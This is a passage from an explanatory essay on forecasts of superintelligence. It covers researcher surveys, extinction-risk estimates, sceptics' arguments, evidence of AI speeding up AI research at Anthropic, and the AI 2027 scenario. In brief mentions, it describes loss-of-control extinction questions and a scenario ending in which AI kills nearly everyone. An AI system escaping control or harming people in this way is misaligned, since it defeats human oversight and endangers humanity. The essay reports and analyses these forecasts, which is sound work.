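
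A smaller change in wording also moved the forecast by 17 years. AI Impacts asked half the respondents in how many years HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both groups were describing the same curve of probability against time, but the 50 percent point was 2040 with the first wording and 2057 with the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

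AI Impacts arrived at 2047 by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. The average reaches 50 percent in that year, but the answers varied widely, and the figure doesn't mean that researchers agree on an even chance of HLMI by then. The average would also be 50 percent if half the respondents were certain that HLMI would exist by 2047 and the other half were certain that it wouldn't.

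The surveys are more useful for detecting changes of opinion, because answers that are biased in the same way each time can still show a shift. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), which reported the first results of the 2022 round, put HLMI 37 years away, compared with 45 in 2016. Since six years had passed, the expected date had hardly moved. It then came forward by thirteen years in the fourteen months to October 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The wording had stayed the same, and among people who answered in the first format, the shift was far too large to be chance.

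### How good the forecasts have been

AI Impacts also asked about 39 specific tasks, and some of the answers can already be checked. In 2023, respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to improve an existing language model by further training, without human help, by 2028. In a small trial in 2026, Conitzer had an ordinary commercial system train a model from scratch, which suggests that AI gained this ability on time or early.

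The surveyed researchers' forecasts were much less accurate for mathematics. They expected AI to write a best-selling novel about twenty years before it could prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals or solve a famous open problem. By October 2026, AI was producing new mathematics in large quantities, roughly two decades earlier than they had forecast.

AI researchers have no special training in forecasting, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, set up a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

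The panel's early record on AI was poor too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one recent set of problems. Later sets may be harder, but the model had reached the 2030 forecast about five years early. The panel may also be too cautious about other kinds of work, but one missed benchmark is only moderate evidence of that. As Epoch's tests showed, models can do very well on benchmarks long before they can do a job.

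The institute also had trouble with wording. It asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23 percent. It first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. The two quantities are different because, if every panelist were sure the share would be 23 percent, they would all see no chance of most of the panel saying that progress had been rapid.

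### After human-level AI

Neither HLMI nor full automation requires AI to be far better than people. AI Impacts came closest to asking about superintelligence when it asked respondents to suppose that HLMI existed and say how soon AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions. In 2023 the median answer was a 10 percent chance within two years and a 60 percent chance within thirty. Combined with the 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047, this implies at least a 30 percent chance of such AI by 2077, though the estimate is rough because it mixes answers to different questions. Müller and Bostrom asked a similar question ten years earlier, and the median answers were 10 and 75 percent.

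AI Impacts also asked respondents about an argument much like Good's, that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. That median was the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though researchers expected human-level AI sooner after ChatGPT arrived. By contrast, the 2009 AAAI panel had wanted to tell the public that such an outcome was unlikely.

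### The chance of extinction

In 2023, AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause in the question | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

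The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. Suppose ten people answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 5 percent. The mean is 16.3 percent, and the two highest answers account for nearly three-quarters of it. If the person who said 80 had said 20, the mean would fall to 10.3 percent and the median would not change.

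A newspaper can accurately quote either the median or the mean, but the median better reflects what a typical researcher thinks. The mean shows that some researchers are far more worried, and anyone who thinks they might be right has a reason to consider the mean too.

People asked about extinction through loss of control gave higher probabilities than people asked about extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is one form of the second and so can't be more likely. No individual was inconsistent, since each saw only one version of the question. Psychologists have found in many other settings that naming a cause makes an event easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely. It would be unwise to treat the 5 percent figure as accurate to better than a factor of two.

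Other surveys give lower figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares several, including a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers whose median estimate for the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent. In a 2022 forecasting exercise, AI experts gave a median of 3 percent for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38 percent. In another study, college graduates gave estimates almost a million times apart depending on whether they first saw examples of unlikely events and their odds. AI researchers are more used to small probabilities, so such examples may affect them less, but nobody has shown how much less.

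Most respondents to AI Impacts' survey who worried about the worst outcome did not predict it, and many were optimistic overall. AI Impacts asked all respondents to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

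### Half and 3 percent

In their UCL questionnaire, O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which left respondents to bring up extinction themselves. They sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories, with up to three for each answer. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse at 9.9, misinformation at 8.8 and the effect on jobs at 7.1. Existential risk appeared in 3.4 percent of answers, or about 126.

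This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because AI Impacts asked how likely an outcome was, while the UCL team asked which worry came first. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may easily worry more about faked videos, which already exist. Similarly, many homeowners would put the chance of a serious fire at a few percent and pay for insurance every year, but would still name the mortgage as their biggest worry about the house.

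AI Impacts' respondents, who also produced the alarming extinction figures, put their concerns in a similar order. Of the eleven scenarios they rated, the spread of false information ranked first, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh.

The 3 percent for existential risk also depends on how the UCL team drew its categories. The team counted three others separately: "alignment and control" (4 percent of answers), "advanced AI", which covered superintelligent or sentient systems (2 percent), and "disempowerment" (1 percent). AI Impacts had included disempowerment and loss of control in its extinction questions. Adding the three categories to existential risk gives up to 10.4 percent, or less if some answers fell into more than one category. That is about the same share as malicious use, the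 largest single category.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. Their data only partly support this. 51 percent of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed, although respondents used their own definitions of AGI. Researchers can expect AGI and still think the main danger is what people will do with it. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5 percent versus 1 percent), but even among them few did.

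UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* makes a more modest claim, that such answers are valuable as evidence of how researchers currently see the risks, not as predictions. That seems right, but the answers date from June and July 2024. As Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out, this was before the first reasoning models came out.

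### Critics and checks

Thomas Dietterich was one of roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take its 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some made respondents assume high-level machine intelligence would be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because AI Impacts asked about extinction without describing how it would happen. Others distrusted the funding, some of which came from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

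Dietterich's point about assuming HLMI applies to the question with five possible effects, but not to the three extinction questions, which were about "future AI advances" or future advanced AI and let people answer zero. Van Erven's objection is stronger, because two respondents who both say 5 percent may have quite different events in mind, and the survey can't show which. Dietterich also doubted that many people had done a careful risk analysis before answering. AI Impacts' own data support him, since only about 10 percent said they had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

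Katja Grace, who leads the research at AI Impacts, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that this treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that it hides how uncertain and varied their views are. However, the results of an open question omit any risk that a respondent takes seriously but ranks second.

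About 85 percent of the people invited ignored the survey, so those who responded may also be unrepresentative. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying participants and by describing the subject only as the future of AI progress. It then used public information, such as employer and number of citations, to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. The share of people working in industry was 61 percent as large among respondents as among non-respondents, and the share of women was 66 percent as large. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to take part as the average invitee. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation, had guessed that senior people would be too busy.

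Mitchell was right about who would answer, but this made little difference to the result. Of all respondents, 58 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, compared with 56 percent of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48 percent of those with twenty years or more in their field. The shortage of people from industry is harder to dismiss as AI research moves into companies, although in 2023 industry respondents gave the same median as the others.

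These checks are limited because they compare people's careers. Two researchers with the same job and the same number of citations may differ in how much they worry about AI, and so in how likely they are to open the email. The invitations also linked to the earlier surveys, so anyone curious could learn what to expect. Bias could greatly change the percentage, but even if everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered zero, more than 1,500 published AI researchers gave at least a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

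One breakdown of the 2023 answers looks like a mistake. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 71 percent of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent of the 621 who had thought little. Those two groups would account for about 1,000 of the roughly 1,030 people in the whole survey who gave such outcomes a chance of 10 percent or more, leaving almost none among the roughly 970 other respondents. Another breakdown puts the median answer of people who had thought more at 5 percent, which is impossible if 71 percent of the same group answered above 10. It would be safer not to quote the 71 percent as proof that thinking about the subject makes researchers worry.

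### What researchers want done

Support for AI safety research has grown. In 2016, 49 percent of AI Impacts' respondents thought that society should give it more priority, and by 2023, 70 percent did. Just over half also said that one of Stuart Russell's main concerns, that advanced AI will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", was at least a very important problem, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Yet 55 percent said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

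AI researchers were divided on how fast AI should advance. In 2023 AI Impacts asked them what rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. Of those who answered, 35 percent chose slower progress, including 5 percent who wanted it much slower, 27 percent chose the current speed and 38 percent chose faster progress. Most did not choose to slow down, even though AI Impacts had told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which removes the worry about a rival getting ahead in Conitzer's game between two developers.

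Three years later, the balance of opinion may have shifted. On 7 November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. If the two surveys had asked similar people the same question, the results would imply that support for slowing down had risen by at least 15 percentage points.

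The questions differ, however. AI Impacts asked about AI progress everywhere and did not offer stopping as an answer. A slowdown at the frontier is easier to support because it would affect a few companies and leave most researchers' own work alone. Given how far a change of wording moved the forecast date of HLMI, differences in the questions and in who was asked could explain some or all of the 15-point gap. The new result is a reason to repeat the 2023 question with the original wording and a similar sample of authors.

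## What are the arguments against forecasts of early superintelligence, and have they held up?

Surveys show what researchers expect, but not whether they have good reasons for expecting it. Sceptics have given five main reasons to doubt that superintelligence will come soon: earlier forecasts failed, intelligence isn't a single quantity that engineers can increase, current methods lack something essential, self-improvement will run into bottlenecks, and people adopt new technology slowly. Some sceptics also named particular things that AI would not do, and many of those predictions had failed by the end of 2026, but a failed prediction doesn't always refute the argument behind it.

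### Earlier forecasts failed

Many other forecasters have been wrong about dates, as Simon and Minsky were. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. More than a third of the forecasters had predicted it would arrive about 15 to 25 years after they were writing. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like older predictions that had already failed. The argument is that a new forecast of "in about twenty years" deserves little attention, because people have been making the same forecast for sixty years.

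Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, tried to explain why AI forecasts go wrong in his 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. One mistake is to assume that an exponential trend will continue. The memory of a $400 iPod doubled roughly every year until it reached 160 gigabytes in 2007. Ten more years of doubling would have given 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone of 2017 had 256, because customers had no use for more. Another mistake is to infer broad competence from performance on one task. A person who can label a photograph "people playing frisbee" also knows that you can't eat a frisbee, but the image-labelling programs of the time could produce that label without any other knowledge of frisbees.

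Unlike most sceptics, Brooks also published a long list of dated predictions, on 1 January 2018, and has scored them publicly every year since. They cover self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He was much closer on self-driving cars than the companies promising them by 2020, though he was sometimes too cautious. For example, he thought no driverless taxi service would pick people up wherever they liked in a major American city before 2032, but Waymo was doing roughly that in San Francisco by 2024, with remote staff to help cars that got stuck. He expected no robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and nobody has built one yet.

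A long run of failed forecasts is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure of a date. But it counts equally against people who are sure that superintelligence is a century away, since they are no better at forecasting it. It also doesn't show that the next forecast will fail. For thirty years, people predicted too early that a computer would beat the world chess champion, but eventually one did.

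In 2025 and 2026 AI progressed faster than most forecasters expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of events and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, though AI experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, but someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Todd had been accused in March 2025 of believing company hype, but most of his own forecasts turned out about right or too slow. The philosopher Dan Williams gives another example in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026). In 2022 superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and it did so in July 2025.

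Most of these forecasts were about benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, where progress is easy to measure. They show that the tendency to expect too much, which Armstrong and Sotala documented, has exceptions, but not that forecasts of superintelligence have become reliable.

### Intelligence is not one quantity

Good's argument treats intelligence as a quantity that a machine can increase by using what it already has. François Chollet, who later created the ARC puzzles, disputed this idea in a 2017 essay on the implausibility of an intelligence explosion. He argued that intelligence is always specialised for some set of problems, a body and an environment. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. He also argued that most of what people can do comes from their civilisation, including its books, tools and other people, so a better brain alone would gain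 little. Chollet pointed out that science already improves itself by producing better instruments and methods. In his view, it still advances at a roughly steady rate, even though the number of scientists has grown enormously.

Chollet appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that, averaged over all possible problems, no problem-solving method does better than any other. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that almost all of those problems are random noise, while the actual world has a great deal of structure. He argued that a mind that is good at finding this structure can be useful in places it was never adapted to, just as human brains evolved on the savannah but enabled people to walk on the Moon.

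The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a related case in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), where she described four fallacies among researchers. The first is assuming that success on a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence. Mitchell quoted Hubert Dreyfus's brother Stuart, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon. The second is expecting tasks that are easy for people to be easy for machines, even though walking through a crowd is harder to automate than chess. The third is being misled by the use of words such as "understand" to describe machines, which Drew McDermott had complained about in 1976. The fourth is assuming that intelligence is all in the brain, so that a machine could have it without a body.

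The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about the same question in the autumn of 2026. Pinker had written that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that his argument needs no elaborate philosophy. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point they will surpass people. He agreed that progress must level off eventually, but saw no reason for it to level off just below the human level.

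Alexander also cited evidence for a general factor of intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have found similar correlations in rats and primates. AI models that are better at translation also tend to be better at writing poems and forecasting political events, often without special training in each task.

Alexander is right that Pinker too often doubted that AI would improve. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making elementary mistakes, such as failing to count two trophies plus one more, but newer models soon stopped making them. In 2023 he doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. Mitchell's warning about first steps also looks weaker now than in 2021, because training on text turned out to help with many other tasks.

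But the correlation is far from perfect. In Epoch's November tests, two models with nearly the same overall score differed by 17 points on office work. A general factor also describes only how abilities vary together among the systems tested so far, so it can't show that one system will outperform everyone at everything. Pinker and Chollet therefore still have a point when they object to treating intelligence as a single quantity. Their objection makes it likely that AI will surpass people at different tasks in different years, as it has been doing, but it doesn't show that AI will take a long time to surpass them at the remaining tasks.

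Pinker's remark about observation and experiment is harder to answer. Thinking alone can't settle how a new drug affects people over twenty years. In 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predicted a similar limit on forecasting. They said AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because much of what decides them can't be known in advance. If they are right, a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still have little advantage on some important questions.

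### Something essential is missing

Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have argued that language models lack something that more data and computing power won't supply. Many researchers agreed. In 2025, 76 percent of respondents to an AAAI survey thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

LeCun's best-known argument is mathematical and starts from the fact that a language model writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a small chance *e* of introducing an error that the model cannot later correct. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, a 100-token answer is right 90 percent of the time, a 1,000-token answer 37 percent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. On this view, such models can never be reliable over long answers, and making them bigger only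 delays the problem.

The formula is correct, but its assumptions don't describe recent models. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back, and they can run their code or send a proof to a checker before they answer. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams notes that others have independently verified the proof. A system whose errors accumulated as LeCun described could not have contributed much to it.

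LeCun also gave an example in a January 2022 podcast. He said that if you push a table, an object on it moves too, and that a model trained only on text would never learn this, even a "GPT-5000". A year later, GPT-4 could answer a question about what happens to the object.

In a March 2022 article called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus argued that neural networks deal poorly with situations unlike their training data and need to be combined with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. He had collected simple questions, including the one about the trophies, that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in AI mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Fourteen months later, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations. Many other researchers had also expected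 slower progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve a problem of this kind.

Marcus has a reasonable defence. In 2025 he argued that models that write and run code are the hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems he had been asking for, and a model that checks its proofs in Lean fits his description even better. LeCun could say something similar, because much of the improvement since GPT-4 came from reinforcement learning rather than from better text prediction.

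The sceptics may well have been right that something was missing in 2022, but they were wrong about how long it would take to find. Anyone who argues that superintelligence is far off because current methods lack something also has to show that the missing piece is hard to discover, and neither LeCun nor Marcus has a good record of judging that. Researchers now have a shorter list of candidates for what is missing, such as learning continuously from experience, judging which research is worth doing, and understanding the physical world. LeCun's case is strongest on the last of these, where results in mathematics are not evidence either way.

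At the end of 2024, Marcus also made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had reviewed Bostrom's book in 2015, about how many of ten tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. The tasks include following an unfamiliar film, writing large programs without bugs, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight.

### Bottlenecks in self-improvement

Even if AI becomes as good at AI research as people are, an intelligence explosion might not follow, though Good was sure that it would. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives two possible reasons. New ideas may become harder to find, or the process of AI improving AI may run short of something that AI can't supply.

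They ask what it would take for AI progress to keep speeding up by itself, without more researchers or more computing power for training. Their answer depends on how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next. Based on past data, a developer has to make training about 15 percent more efficient to gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index from better algorithms alone. Research effort and efficiency have both been growing about threefold a year, so a 15 percent gain in efficiency should take about 15 percent more research effort. Progress therefore sustains itself if a model that is one point better makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. If the gain is smaller, progress slows down unless developers add more researchers or chips.

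Cunningham and colleagues made what they call a rough calculation of the actual figure. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was about zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 percent a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the threshold. The engineers would have needed to become roughly ten times as productive to reach it.

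The 9 percent figure could be too high or too low. Engineers probably overestimate how much AI helps them. In an early-2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took about 20 percent longer on tasks when they used AI, although they believed it had made them faster. But the figure is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. They do not rule out that the gain will cross the threshold soon.

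A bottleneck could limit the gain. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient, the total computing power needed falls only by about half, because the other uses as much as before. Progress would come in a spurt and then stall until AI learned to improve the second process too.

Computing power is the bottleneck that sceptics mention most. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals computing power multiplied by either computing power or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising only the quality of the algorithms to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, but doubling both to 20 raises it to 400. Real algorithms aren't that dependent on scale, but evidence suggests that many of the best improvements have worked mainly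 on large models. Researchers also need computing power to try out ideas, so even a thousand brilliant AI researchers would be limited by the supply of chips. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development computing power for experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

Data could also run short, particularly for skills that are hard to practise and grade automatically. Local opposition can stop data centres, and developers cancelled at least 20 in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

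Until recently, nobody outside the companies could check any of this. Then METR sent a small team to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. The team examined internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

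METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the 1.9 figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although AI could not yet make very important contributions to the core of model training without people. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

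This is the best evidence so far against the bottleneck argument, and it surprised people who were already worried. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed progress up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

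However, Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including the details about bottlenecks, saying that it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to take METR's word on bottlenecks, the point that matters most here. METR did say what kinds of evidence it could not show, and it disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic.

METR's result is also compatible with the 9 percent that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. AI can make a company twice as fast without starting a self-sustaining loop, just as a faster microscope can speed up a laboratory once. A speed-up that kept growing after the company stopped adding people and chips would show such a loop, but no frontier lab has stopped adding either.

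Conitzer thinks researchers don't even know how to reason about what would follow. The process might fizzle out and leave somewhat better AI. If it took off, the result could be AI that does today's digital work far better, AI that also runs factories and robots but reasons in ways people can follow, or AI whose thinking is so far beyond us that asking for our opinion would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. He doubts that anybody has a good argument about which of these to expect. He also points out that AI researchers used to find that methods worked less well than they had hoped, but that lately some methods have worked much better. This is a reason for caution about sceptical arguments that rely on difficulties nobody has yet met.

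### Adoption takes longer than invention

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the best-known version of the last argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and spreading those products through the economy as separate stages that move at different speeds. Factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the productivity gain came about forty years later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. In hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes can do serious harm, people will rightly want evidence before they hand work over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to change the economy over decades. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

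The economic figures mostly support the arguments against early superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Todd, who thinks most people underestimated AI, agrees that it has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

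Spending on AI is growing faster. Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion in September 2026. Programmers have also adopted AI so quickly that its effect on their work is becoming difficult to study. METR tried to repeat its trial with newer tools, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do some of the tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which likely discouraged some developers. Those who stayed away were probably the ones who benefited most from AI, so the new results are likely to underestimate how much it helps.

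Programming matters here because a frontier lab can use AI in its own research without a regulator's approval, and it has strong reasons to do so immediately. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could make AI rapidly better at designing algorithms, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, while the rest of the economy changes slowly. Slow adoption in hospitals is therefore weak evidence that superintelligence is far away. It is much stronger evidence that the world won't be transformed the year after superintelligence arrives, although a sufficiently capable AI might do much of the work of redesigning factories to use it.

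Anthropic accepts part of the argument. Two of its staff wrote, in a passage on recursive self-improvement that Conitzer quotes, that more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates". They expected such bottlenecks to set the pace at which most people experience the change, even if laboratory research ran much faster. Conitzer thinks this sounds too tame for what would happen if self-improvement really took off.

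The normal-technology view has also changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They still think that people and organisations will determine the pace of AI's effects, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable work and on open-ended work. That is close to what Cunningham and colleagues mean by a narrow acceleration. The remaining disagreement is about whether gains on verifiable work will spread to open-ended work.

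### *AI 2027*, a forecast with dates

Most arguments about early superintelligence are hard to test because they give few details. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is an exception. It describes the next few years almost month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Alexander is the blogger who argued with Pinker. In their scenario, AI automates programming in early 2027, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence around the end of that year. In one ending, it kills nearly everyone in 2030. Kokotajlo and his colleagues called 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later, which many readers missed.

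In the model behind the scenario, the forecasters used two methods to estimate when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive. One extended the trend in METR's time horizons to a length they thought would be enough to replace programmers. The other started from a benchmark of AI research tasks and added time for the ways real work is harder. To get from the superhuman coder to superintelligence, they estimated how long human researchers would need for each further step and divided that by the speed-up from AI. They guessed that superhuman coders would make research five times faster and superhuman AI researchers 25 times faster. A step that would take people four years would then take about ten months with superhuman coders and two months with superhuman AI researchers.

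The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from a physicist who blogs as titotal. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5/(1 − 0.9), or 45 months. The starting point and the target then hardly matter. Ten doublings take 29 months, and twenty doublings, for a target a thousand times longer, take only 40. With a constant doubling time, they would take 45 and 90 months. The early date came largely from the assumed shape of the curve, and there were too few data points to establish that shape. Titotal also found that a widely shared graph did not match the model's output, and the model's authors later acknowledged the error.

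The forecasters disagreed among themselves from the start. FutureSearch (2025), a company that co-wrote the forecast for superhuman coders, expected them to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the forecast, distrusted his own model enough to set his median at 2030 instead of the model's estimate of December 2028.

The scenario is specific enough to compare with events. The figures in the table come from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and Todd.

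| Milestone | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| China merges its main AI projects | mid-2026 | had not happened by August 2026 |

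In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that events were moving at about 65 percent of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario. By August they had raised this to between 70 and 90 percent, depending on the method. That is a good record for a scenario that many people dismissed as science fiction. But the milestones up to then were mostly easy to predict because they continued existing trends. The scenario's distinctive claim, about what happens after AI automates programming, hasn't been tested.

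The forecasters' own dates have moved back and forth. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of programming was late 2029. By April, he had moved it to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that this was mainly because time horizons had grown faster than they expected.

In August they changed the method, partly because nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough to replace a programmer. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* instead starts from how much AI speeds programmers up. Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2 times, a gain of 1 over working without AI. He assumed that the gain doubles every five months, and that programming is fully automated when the speed-up reaches 20 times, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If the gain doubles every three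 and a half months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, the date is November 2027. The new method is easier to follow than the old one, but a difference of a month and a half in the doubling time still moves the date by half a year.

By METR's subsequent assessment, AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times (2^0.8) if Anthropic was moving twice as fast and AI was responsible for 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) noted that this speedup came five months earlier than *AI 2027* had forecast. Three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given it less than a 4 percent chance. All of them now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They put the chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work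 before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

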